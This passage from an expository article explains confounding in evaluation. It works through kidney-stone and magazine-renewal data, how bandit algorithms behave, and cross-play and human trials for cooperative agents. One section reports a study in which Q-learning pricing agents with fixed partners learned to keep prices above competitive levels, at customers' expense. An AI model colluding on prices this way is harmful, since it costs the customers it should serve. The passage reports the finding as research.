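Later evidence only partly supports open surgery. In *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery for surgical treatment of patients*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019) combined studies of staghorn stones, large stones that branch through the inside of the kidney. Immediately after treatment, the odds of being free of stones were 71% lower with the keyhole operation than with open surgery. By the final assessment there was no significant difference (odds ratio 1.17, 95% interval 0.64 to 2.15). The keyhole operation also caused fewer complications. The corresponding odds ratio for large stones in the 1986 data is 0.81, well inside the 2019 interval.

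### Magazine renewals

The second record comes from a 1982 article by Wagner. In early 1979, the publishers of *American History Illustrated* found that 64% of the subscriptions due in February had been renewed, up from 51% in January. They then looked at how the subscribers had originally signed up.

| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 2,918 of 3,594 (81%) | 704 of 884 (80%) |
| Previous renewal | 14,488 of 18,364 (79%) | 3,907 of 5,140 (76%) |
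| Direct mail | 1,783 of 2,986 (60%) | 1,134 of 2,224 (51%) |
| Subscription service | 4,343 of 20,862 (21%) | 122 of 864 (14%) |
| Catalog agent | 13 of 149 (9%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| All subscribers | 23,545 of 45,955 (51%) | 5,869 of 9,157 (64%) |

Xing and colleagues' table swaps the two numbers in February's total, listing 9,157 renewals among 5,869 customers. The categories add up to 5,869 renewals among 9,157 customers, as given here, and the 64% is correct.

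January did better in all five categories. Its total is lower because subscription services, whose customers rarely renew, supplied 45% of its subscribers and only 9% of February's. Over both months, the five categories make up 8.1%, 42.6%, 9.5%, 39.4% and 0.4% of subscribers, in the order of the table. With these weights, the adjusted renewal rates are

- January: 0.081 × 0.812 + 0.426 × 0.789 + 0.095 × 0.597 + 0.394 × 0.208 + 0.004 × 0.087 ≈ 0.54
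- February: 0.081 × 0.796 + 0.426 × 0.760 + 0.095 × 0.510 + 0.394 × 0.141 + 0.004 × 0.044 ≈ 0.49

Five sixths of the subscribers are from January, so these weights are close to January's own mix. With February's mix, January's rate would be 0.69, against 0.64 for February. The choice of mix changes the rates a lot, but January's lead stays between four and five points.

The lead of 4.8 points is far larger than its standard error of 0.6, but its cause is unclear. Xing and colleagues treat each month's content as a policy and conclude that readers preferred January's. However, nobody picks the month to suit the subscriber. A renewal presumably comes up when the subscription runs out, so its month depends on when the reader signed up and for how long.

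Adjusting for the category could still be right. Suppose a subscription service ran a large sales campaign one January and sold one-year subscriptions. The campaign would explain both why so many customers were due for renewal the next January and why so few of them renewed. It would be a common cause of month and outcome, and adjusting for the category would block the path through it.

Even so, the adjusted lead would reflect everything that differed between the two months, including any change in the renewal letters, the price or the season. A subscriber deciding in January has also read earlier issues, so the decision can't depend only on the January issue. To find out which content readers prefer, the publishers could send two versions of the magazine to randomly chosen groups of subscribers and compare their renewal rates.

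### What the learning algorithms found

Xing and colleagues did not run the algorithms on new patients or subscribers. They generated simulated feedback from the success rates in the two tables, adding random noise with an average of zero to each rate, and ran every algorithm ten times. Besides CTCAT and ordinary Q-learning, they tested four standard methods for learning by trial and error:

- UCB1 picks the option with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus, which is larger for options it has seldom tried.
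- Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the highest.
- EXP3 picks at random, with higher probabilities for options that have paid well.
- Optimistic Q-learning starts with high estimates, so that untried options look attractive.

The first two rows of the table are the values calculated from the records, and the others are the algorithms' final estimates.

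| | Open surgery | Closed surgery | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed value | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Adjusted value | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Q-learning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| CTCAT | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| UCB1 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| EXP3 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

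Q-learning's estimates match the observed values and CTCAT's match the adjusted ones, all to within about 0.01. CTCAT's estimates for the two operations vary more between runs, by 0.02 instead of 0.01, as expected when the rewards are multiplied. A success with open surgery counts as 2.05 for a small stone and 0.65 for a large one, which makes the standard deviation of the rewards about 1.7 times as large.

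The agreement confirms that CTCAT carries out the textbook adjustment correctly, with five unequal groups as well as with two. Whether the adjustment was appropriate depends on how the patients came to have each operation, which the agreement doesn't test. The ten runs don't make the medical conclusion more certain, because they all reuse the same 700 patients.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling assign open surgery a success rate of 0.14, which is far below its rate for either stone size, so confounding cannot explain it. Xing and colleagues don't comment on these values. An algorithm that stops choosing an option after early bad luck can underestimate its success rate, but this effect is too small to explain 0.14. Even an algorithm that stopped choosing open surgery after its first failure would record an average success rate of about 0.57.

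A more likely cause is that the estimates started at zero and rose slightly with each trial. If each trial moved the estimate 1% of the way toward the latest result, it would be about 0.14 after 20 trials. UCB1 and Thompson sampling try an option less often once it looks worse, so its estimate could remain near the starting value. EXP3 keeps trying both options more evenly, which would explain its intermediate values.

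The same explanation fits the optimistic learner's results, but here the estimates start high and fall. Once the estimate for open surgery drops below the one for closed surgery, the learner is unlikely to choose open surgery again. The losing option's final estimate is two hundredths below the winner's in both data sets, at 0.82 and 0.63, although its observed values are 0.78 and 0.51. These final estimates depend on where the learner stopped exploring and are not useful for judging how good the options are.

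It is more surprising that these four algorithms preferred closed surgery at all. They choose treatments without data on stone size, so nothing about the patient should influence the choice. If the simulation had drawn patients from the same population for both treatments, closed surgery would have succeeded 78% of the time and open surgery 83%. Instead, all four algorithms estimated a success rate of about 83% for closed surgery. The simulation therefore seems to have drawn patients in the proportions recorded for each treatment, so 77% of the patients assigned to closed surgery had small stones.

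In that simulation, the choice of operation changes which patients arrive, and always choosing closed surgery succeeds 83% of the time. UCB1 and the others therefore found the better option for the simulation. But a hospital that switched to closed surgery would still have the same patients, and by the adjusted figures its success rate would be about 78%. A fairer test would draw the patient first and hide the stone size from the algorithm. With enough trials, UCB1 should then prefer open surgery without any reweighting.

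## Studies that assign partners by design

Drawing a patient first and then choosing the treatment without regard to who the patient is amounts to assigning treatments at random. An evaluator who can run new episodes can likewise draw the partners first and choose the policy without regard to them, which leaves no confounding to adjust for.

### Random and balanced assignment

Suppose the warehouse operator tosses a coin before each shift to choose policy A or B. The coin toss does not depend on which robot is on duty, so p(n | π) = p(n), and each policy's observed value equals its causal value for the robots in the trial. The coin toss also prevents unrecorded causes, such as the day's traffic, from affecting the choice of policy, which adjusting for the robot cannot do.

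Randomization makes the two values equal on average, but a single trial can still be uneven by chance. With 100 shifts per policy and two equally common robots, the new robot's share has a standard error of 5 points under each policy, so the two shares typically differ by about 7 points. Because the robots' success rates are 50 points apart, this imbalance typically changes the measured difference between the policies by 3.5 points, a third of the true difference. A balanced design removes this noise by giving each policy exactly 50 shifts with each robot. The operator should still choose those shifts at random, because this design does not balance traffic.

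In simulation, an evaluator can easily have every agent play with each partner equally often, because any two programs can be paired as often as necessary. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking game in which each player sees only a small area around itself. Every agent tested plays with the same 12 partners, none of which it met in training. It plays five episodes with each partner from each of the two starting positions, for a total of 120 episodes. In the most open of the four kitchens, the paper's agent, PIP, scored 249, against 166 and 163 for its two closest rivals, GOAT and GAMMA. All three played with the same partners equally often, so PIP's lead did not come from having easier partners.

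Yang and colleagues trained 24 candidate partners, each with different incentives, such as a reward for washing plates or a penalty for delivering dishes. They then picked the 12 whose best responses differed most from one another, so the 12 are not a random sample of any population. Partners of one type are assumed to share a best response, so this pool is far from being a single type. The best policy may therefore depend on how much weight each partner gets, and equal weights are only one choice.

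### Self-play, cross-play and held-out partners

Most evaluations of cooperative agents choose partners in one of a few standard ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several of them. In self-play, an agent works with copies of itself. In cross-play, its partners come from other training runs of the same method, which differ only in their random seeds. In held-out cross-play, its partners were trained with other methods. The paper also tests agents with people and with human proxies, which are programs trained to imitate recorded human play.

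The partner distribution is part of the definition of each score. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write cross-play for two players as an expected value. Suppose training run 1 produces a policy f₁ for the first role and s₁ for the second, run 2 produces f₂ and s₂, and J is the expected return of a pair. The cross-play score is the average, over independent runs of the method, of

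[J(f₁, s₂) + J(f₂, s₁)] / 2.

For held-out cross-play, the second run comes from a different method.

Ni and colleagues use a small signaling game to show why agents can do well in self-play and badly in cross-play. A sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks a letter from A to D, and a receiver guesses the number. A correct guess scores 1 point and a wrong guess loses 1 point. One pair might learn to send 1, 2, 3 and 4 as A, B, C and D, while another learns A, C, B and D. Each pair scores 16 over 16 rounds. If the first sender plays with the second receiver and the receiver doesn't adapt, half the guesses are wrong and the expected score is 0.

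An invented score matrix shows how the choice of partners can change a ranking. Methods X and Y each produced agents in two training runs, and H₁ and H₂ are partners from other sources.

| Agent | with X₁ | with X₂ | with Y₁ | with Y₂ | with H₁ | with H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 100 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| X₂ | 10 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Y₁ | 30 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
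| Y₂ | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

X scores higher than Y in self-play (100 to 80) and with the held-out partners H₁ and H₂ (60 to 50), but Y scores higher in cross-play (70 to 10).

Only the last comparison gives both methods the same partners. In self-play, the training run is a common cause of the policy and the partner, and no adjustment can separate their effects because each policy has played with only one partner. Cross-play removes the dependence on a particular run, but each method's agents still play only with partners trained by the same method. These scores instead measure how well a group of agents would work together if one method had trained them all. An operator who will supply every robot in the warehouse needs that measurement, as did the operator installing copies of one program.

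Kang and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a kitchen called Forced Coordination. They compared IPPO, a standard method that trains by self-play, with their own method, SBC, which trains an agent with partners that are penalized for entering certain situations and so have to find other ways to do the task. IPPO scored 200 in self-play and 10 in cross-play, while SBC scored 193 and 160. In a game where four agents must spread out to four destinations, IPPO scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, while SBC scored 982 and 957.

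They also report the gap between the two scores as a measure of how much an agent depends on familiar partners. An agent that performs equally poorly with every partner can also have a small gap. For example, in Forced Coordination, a method called MEP had the smallest gap, 5 points, with scores of 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play.

### Averages that leave out different partners

Even when every agent plays with every partner, the evaluator can reintroduce confounding by averaging over different partners for different agents. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) provides an example. Two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Simmons and colleagues trained the engine player with four kinds of partner: those with human-like reaction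 delays and limits on perception, those from a population of agents, those from saved stages of self-play training, and those trained jointly with the engine player. They then ran 96,000 test episodes in a balanced design, with new partners of all four kinds.

| Partners in training | Score with the same kind | Score with the other three kinds | Score with all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203 | 267 | 251 |
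| Population | 278 | 243 | 252 |
| Saved stages | 280 | 233 | 244 |
| Joint training | 243 | 223 | 228 |

The agent trained with human-like partners leads by 24 points in the third column because of the mix of partners it was tested with. Human-like partners were the hardest for every agent, and this column leaves them out for that agent only. When Simmons and colleagues compared that agent with the population-trained agent on 30 partners of kinds that neither had trained with, it was 4.5 points behind, with a 95% interval from 11.4 behind to 1.9 ahead. They warn about the difference in partners and rely on the comparison with shared partners.

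Kang and colleagues' held-out averages have a milder form of the problem. Each method's average excludes the partners which that method trained, so the averages cover different partners. They also publish a table of scores for every pairing, which readers can use to compare two methods on the partners common to both.

The precision of an average score depends on the number of partners as well as the number of episodes. Scores varied across the 15 human-like partners with a standard deviation of more than 100 points. An average over those 15 therefore has a standard error of at least 26 points as an estimate for human-like partners in general, and playing more episodes with the same 15 would not reduce it. Simmons and colleagues account for this by resampling partners as well as training runs to calculate their intervals. Yang and colleagues' 120 episodes likewise include only 12 partners.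 Estimates of the differences between agents are more precise than estimates of their scores, because a hard partner lowers every agent's score.

### Trials with people

In a trial where agents are partnered with people, if every person plays with every agent, each agent meets the same mix of skilled and unskilled players.

Yang and colleagues had 66 people play one two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. The average score was 476 with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 preferred PIP. Kang and colleagues had 40 people each play 35 one-minute games, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens. They did not know which method they were playing with, and the order was counterbalanced so that no method systematically came early or late. The agents for each method came from five training runs, which makes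 it less likely that one lucky run decided the result. SBC had the highest average in all five kitchens.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that keeps estimating which of several strategies its partner is following and plays the response it learned for that strategy. The trial recruited 119 people. Each played one four-minute game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an agent that plays a single best response to the whole training population. Each person played all three games in the same kitchen, which was one of three used in the trial. Average team scores differed between the agents, F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = .003, which means that the variation between the agents' averages was nearly six times what chance would produce. Follow-up statistical tests found that teams scored higher with TALENTS than with either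 of the other agents. These figures don't give the size of the differences in score.

### What can still bias a trial with people

The order in which people play with the agents matters because people improve with practice. If players score 40 in their first game, 50 in their second and 60 in their third regardless of the agent, an agent that always comes last gains 20 points over one that always comes first. Randomizing or counterbalancing the order removes this advantage. The description of the TALENTS trial doesn't include the order of the agents, so a practice effect is harder to rule out there.

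Counterbalancing does not remove everything that people carry over from one agent to the next. Suppose playing with one agent teaches people a habit that adds 6 points to their next game. If three agents are played in all six orders, each of the other two comes directly after this agent in two of the six orders and gains 2 points on average, while this agent gains nothing because it never follows itself. An evaluator can check for this by comparing only each person's first game. In the trial by Yang and colleagues, that would leave about 22 people per agent.

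People change how they play during a game, partly in response to the agent. The changes the agent causes are part of its policy's effect, so the evaluator should not adjust for them. But a two-minute game shows only the start of this adaptation. An agent that is easy to understand may do better in a short trial than one with better but unfamiliar habits, and the ranking may reverse after a week. Simmons and colleagues limit their claims to first encounters for this reason.

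**Exclusions after play.** The TALENTS trial dropped the games of inactive players and the survey answers of people who failed trap questions meant to catch careless responses. The score test is reported as F(2, 166). With three agents and three groups of people, the second number should be six less than twice the number of people. That implies the test included about 86 people, so roughly 33 of the 119 were missing. The corresponding figure for the ratings implies about 64 people.

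Dropping inactive players biases the result if an agent made them give up, but not if they would have been inactive with any agent. Suppose 100 people play with both of two agents. With the first, 10 people give up and score 0, and the rest score 50, for an average of 45. With the second, 30 people give up, including the same 10, and the rest score 60, for an average of 42. If the evaluator removes everyone who gave up in either game, the averages become 50 and 60, and the worse agent appears better. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, just as it did not when engineers deleted failed shifts from the warehouse log. An evaluator can avoid it by screening people during the tutorial, before they meet any agent, or by reporting the scores with everyone included.

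### Fixed and reshuffled partners in training

A fair test measures policies as they came out of training, but the choice of partners during training can change those policies. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested this in a simulated market where two sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time. Four agents learned their prices by Q-learning. In half of the runs, each agent kept one partner throughout, and in the other half, the agents changed partners at random about every 50 rounds. Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents could see their rivals' past prices and whether they could exchange messages. They preregistered the main hypothesis and the analysis.

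On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit level and 1 is what a monopolist would earn, keeping the same partner raised the sellers' profits by an average of 0.27 over training (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35), at their customers' expense. The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs.

Keeping partners fixed raised profits just as much when the agents could not see each other's prices as when they could. With hidden prices, the profit level was 0.53 for fixed partners and 0.23 for reshuffled ones. Punishment for price cuts, the usual explanation for high prices between long-term rivals, therefore cannot be the whole explanation here. The difference lasted to the end of training with hidden prices, but with visible prices the final difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The breakdown by visibility was not part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the overall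 result.

One possible mechanism is that two learners that keep meeting inflate each other's estimates. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, and both come to overvalue their current prices. Arslan and colleagues found only partial support for this, but a control experiment with a simpler learner shows that the change of partner matters, not just the interruption. With only two agents in the market, reshuffling could not give either a new partner, and the effect disappeared.

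Arslan and colleagues then paired the trained fixed-partner agents with agents they had not trained with, and the fixed-partner agents' profit level fell by 0.18. Dependence on one partner may not explain this drop, because in the simpler learner, agents trained with reshuffled partners also lost 0.18 when paired with agents they had never trained with. Fixed-partner agents lost 0.28 in that test, but the difference is too uncertain to show that fixed partners made the agents more dependent.

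The experiment intervenes on the training arrangement, not the policy. An evaluator who tests two frozen policies with randomly assigned partners gets correct values for them, but those values may not hold for the policies that the same algorithms would learn with different training partners.

### From one pool of partners to another

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's effect with the partners in the trial. Weighting can extend that estimate to a different mix of the same partners, but not to kinds of partners that weren't in the trial.

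*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) scored the same agents with several pools of partners. In one of its games, two agents build an object together and must settle on one of several ways to do it, some better than others. Each partner in the first pool sticks to one way, while partners in the second can follow several and adapt to the agent.

| | Partners with one fixed way | Partners that adapt |
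|---|---|---|
| SyKLRBR | 81.3 | 2.9 |
| ConventionPlay | 74.3 | 75.1 |

SyKLRBR, an existing method, is better with the first pool and almost useless with the second. Sriraman and colleagues explain that an agent trained to follow its partner's lead waits for the partner to commit, and an adaptive partner waits too. ConventionPlay trains with both kinds of partner, so it learns to try a better way first and give in if the partner doesn't follow. This makes it score slightly lower with a stubborn partner. By these figures, ConventionPlay has the higher average once about 9% of partners are adaptive. SyKLRBR would have won a perfectly balanced trial with the first pool alone, and the results would have shown no sign of its poor performance with adaptive partners.

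For many applications, people are the partners who matter most, and they may differ from simulated partners in ways that change a ranking. Simmons and colleagues recorded 20 people playing the landing game alone. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 6.12 times for ordinary trained agents and 1.62 times for agents with human-like limits. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the ordinary agents were about six times as far from the people as two random halves of the human group were from each other, and the agents with human-like limits were about three and a half times as far.

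Simmons and colleagues write that researchers have rarely tested directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. They plan a trial in which 100 people will play with each of their four kinds of agent, to compare the resulting ranking with the one from cross-play.

The three human trials already allow a rough comparison between human and simulated partners, because each team tested its agents with both. In each trial, the agent that came first overall with simulated partners also came first with people. But PIP's lead over GOAT shrank from 50% with simulated partners in the open kitchen to 29% with people. GOAT and GAMMA were close in both tests. GOAT scored slightly higher with people, but participants gave GAMMA better ratings.

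One TALENTS result may not carry over to human partners. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, TALENTS did worse than the single best response when paired with simulated partners, whichever population had supplied the training partners. The published test with people averages over three kitchens, so it does not show whether TALENTS would also do worse there with people. The simulated and human tests also differ in more than the partner, because the researchers slowed the agents to human speed for the human trial.

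This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that simulated rankings hold with people. With only three agents, two unrelated rankings would have the same winner a third of the time. In each case the winner was the team's own new method, and a team whose method failed with people might have been less likely to publish the trial. A stronger test would compare many agents from different teams, including some that do well in simulation for reasons that might not carry over to people, such as relying on very fast reactions.
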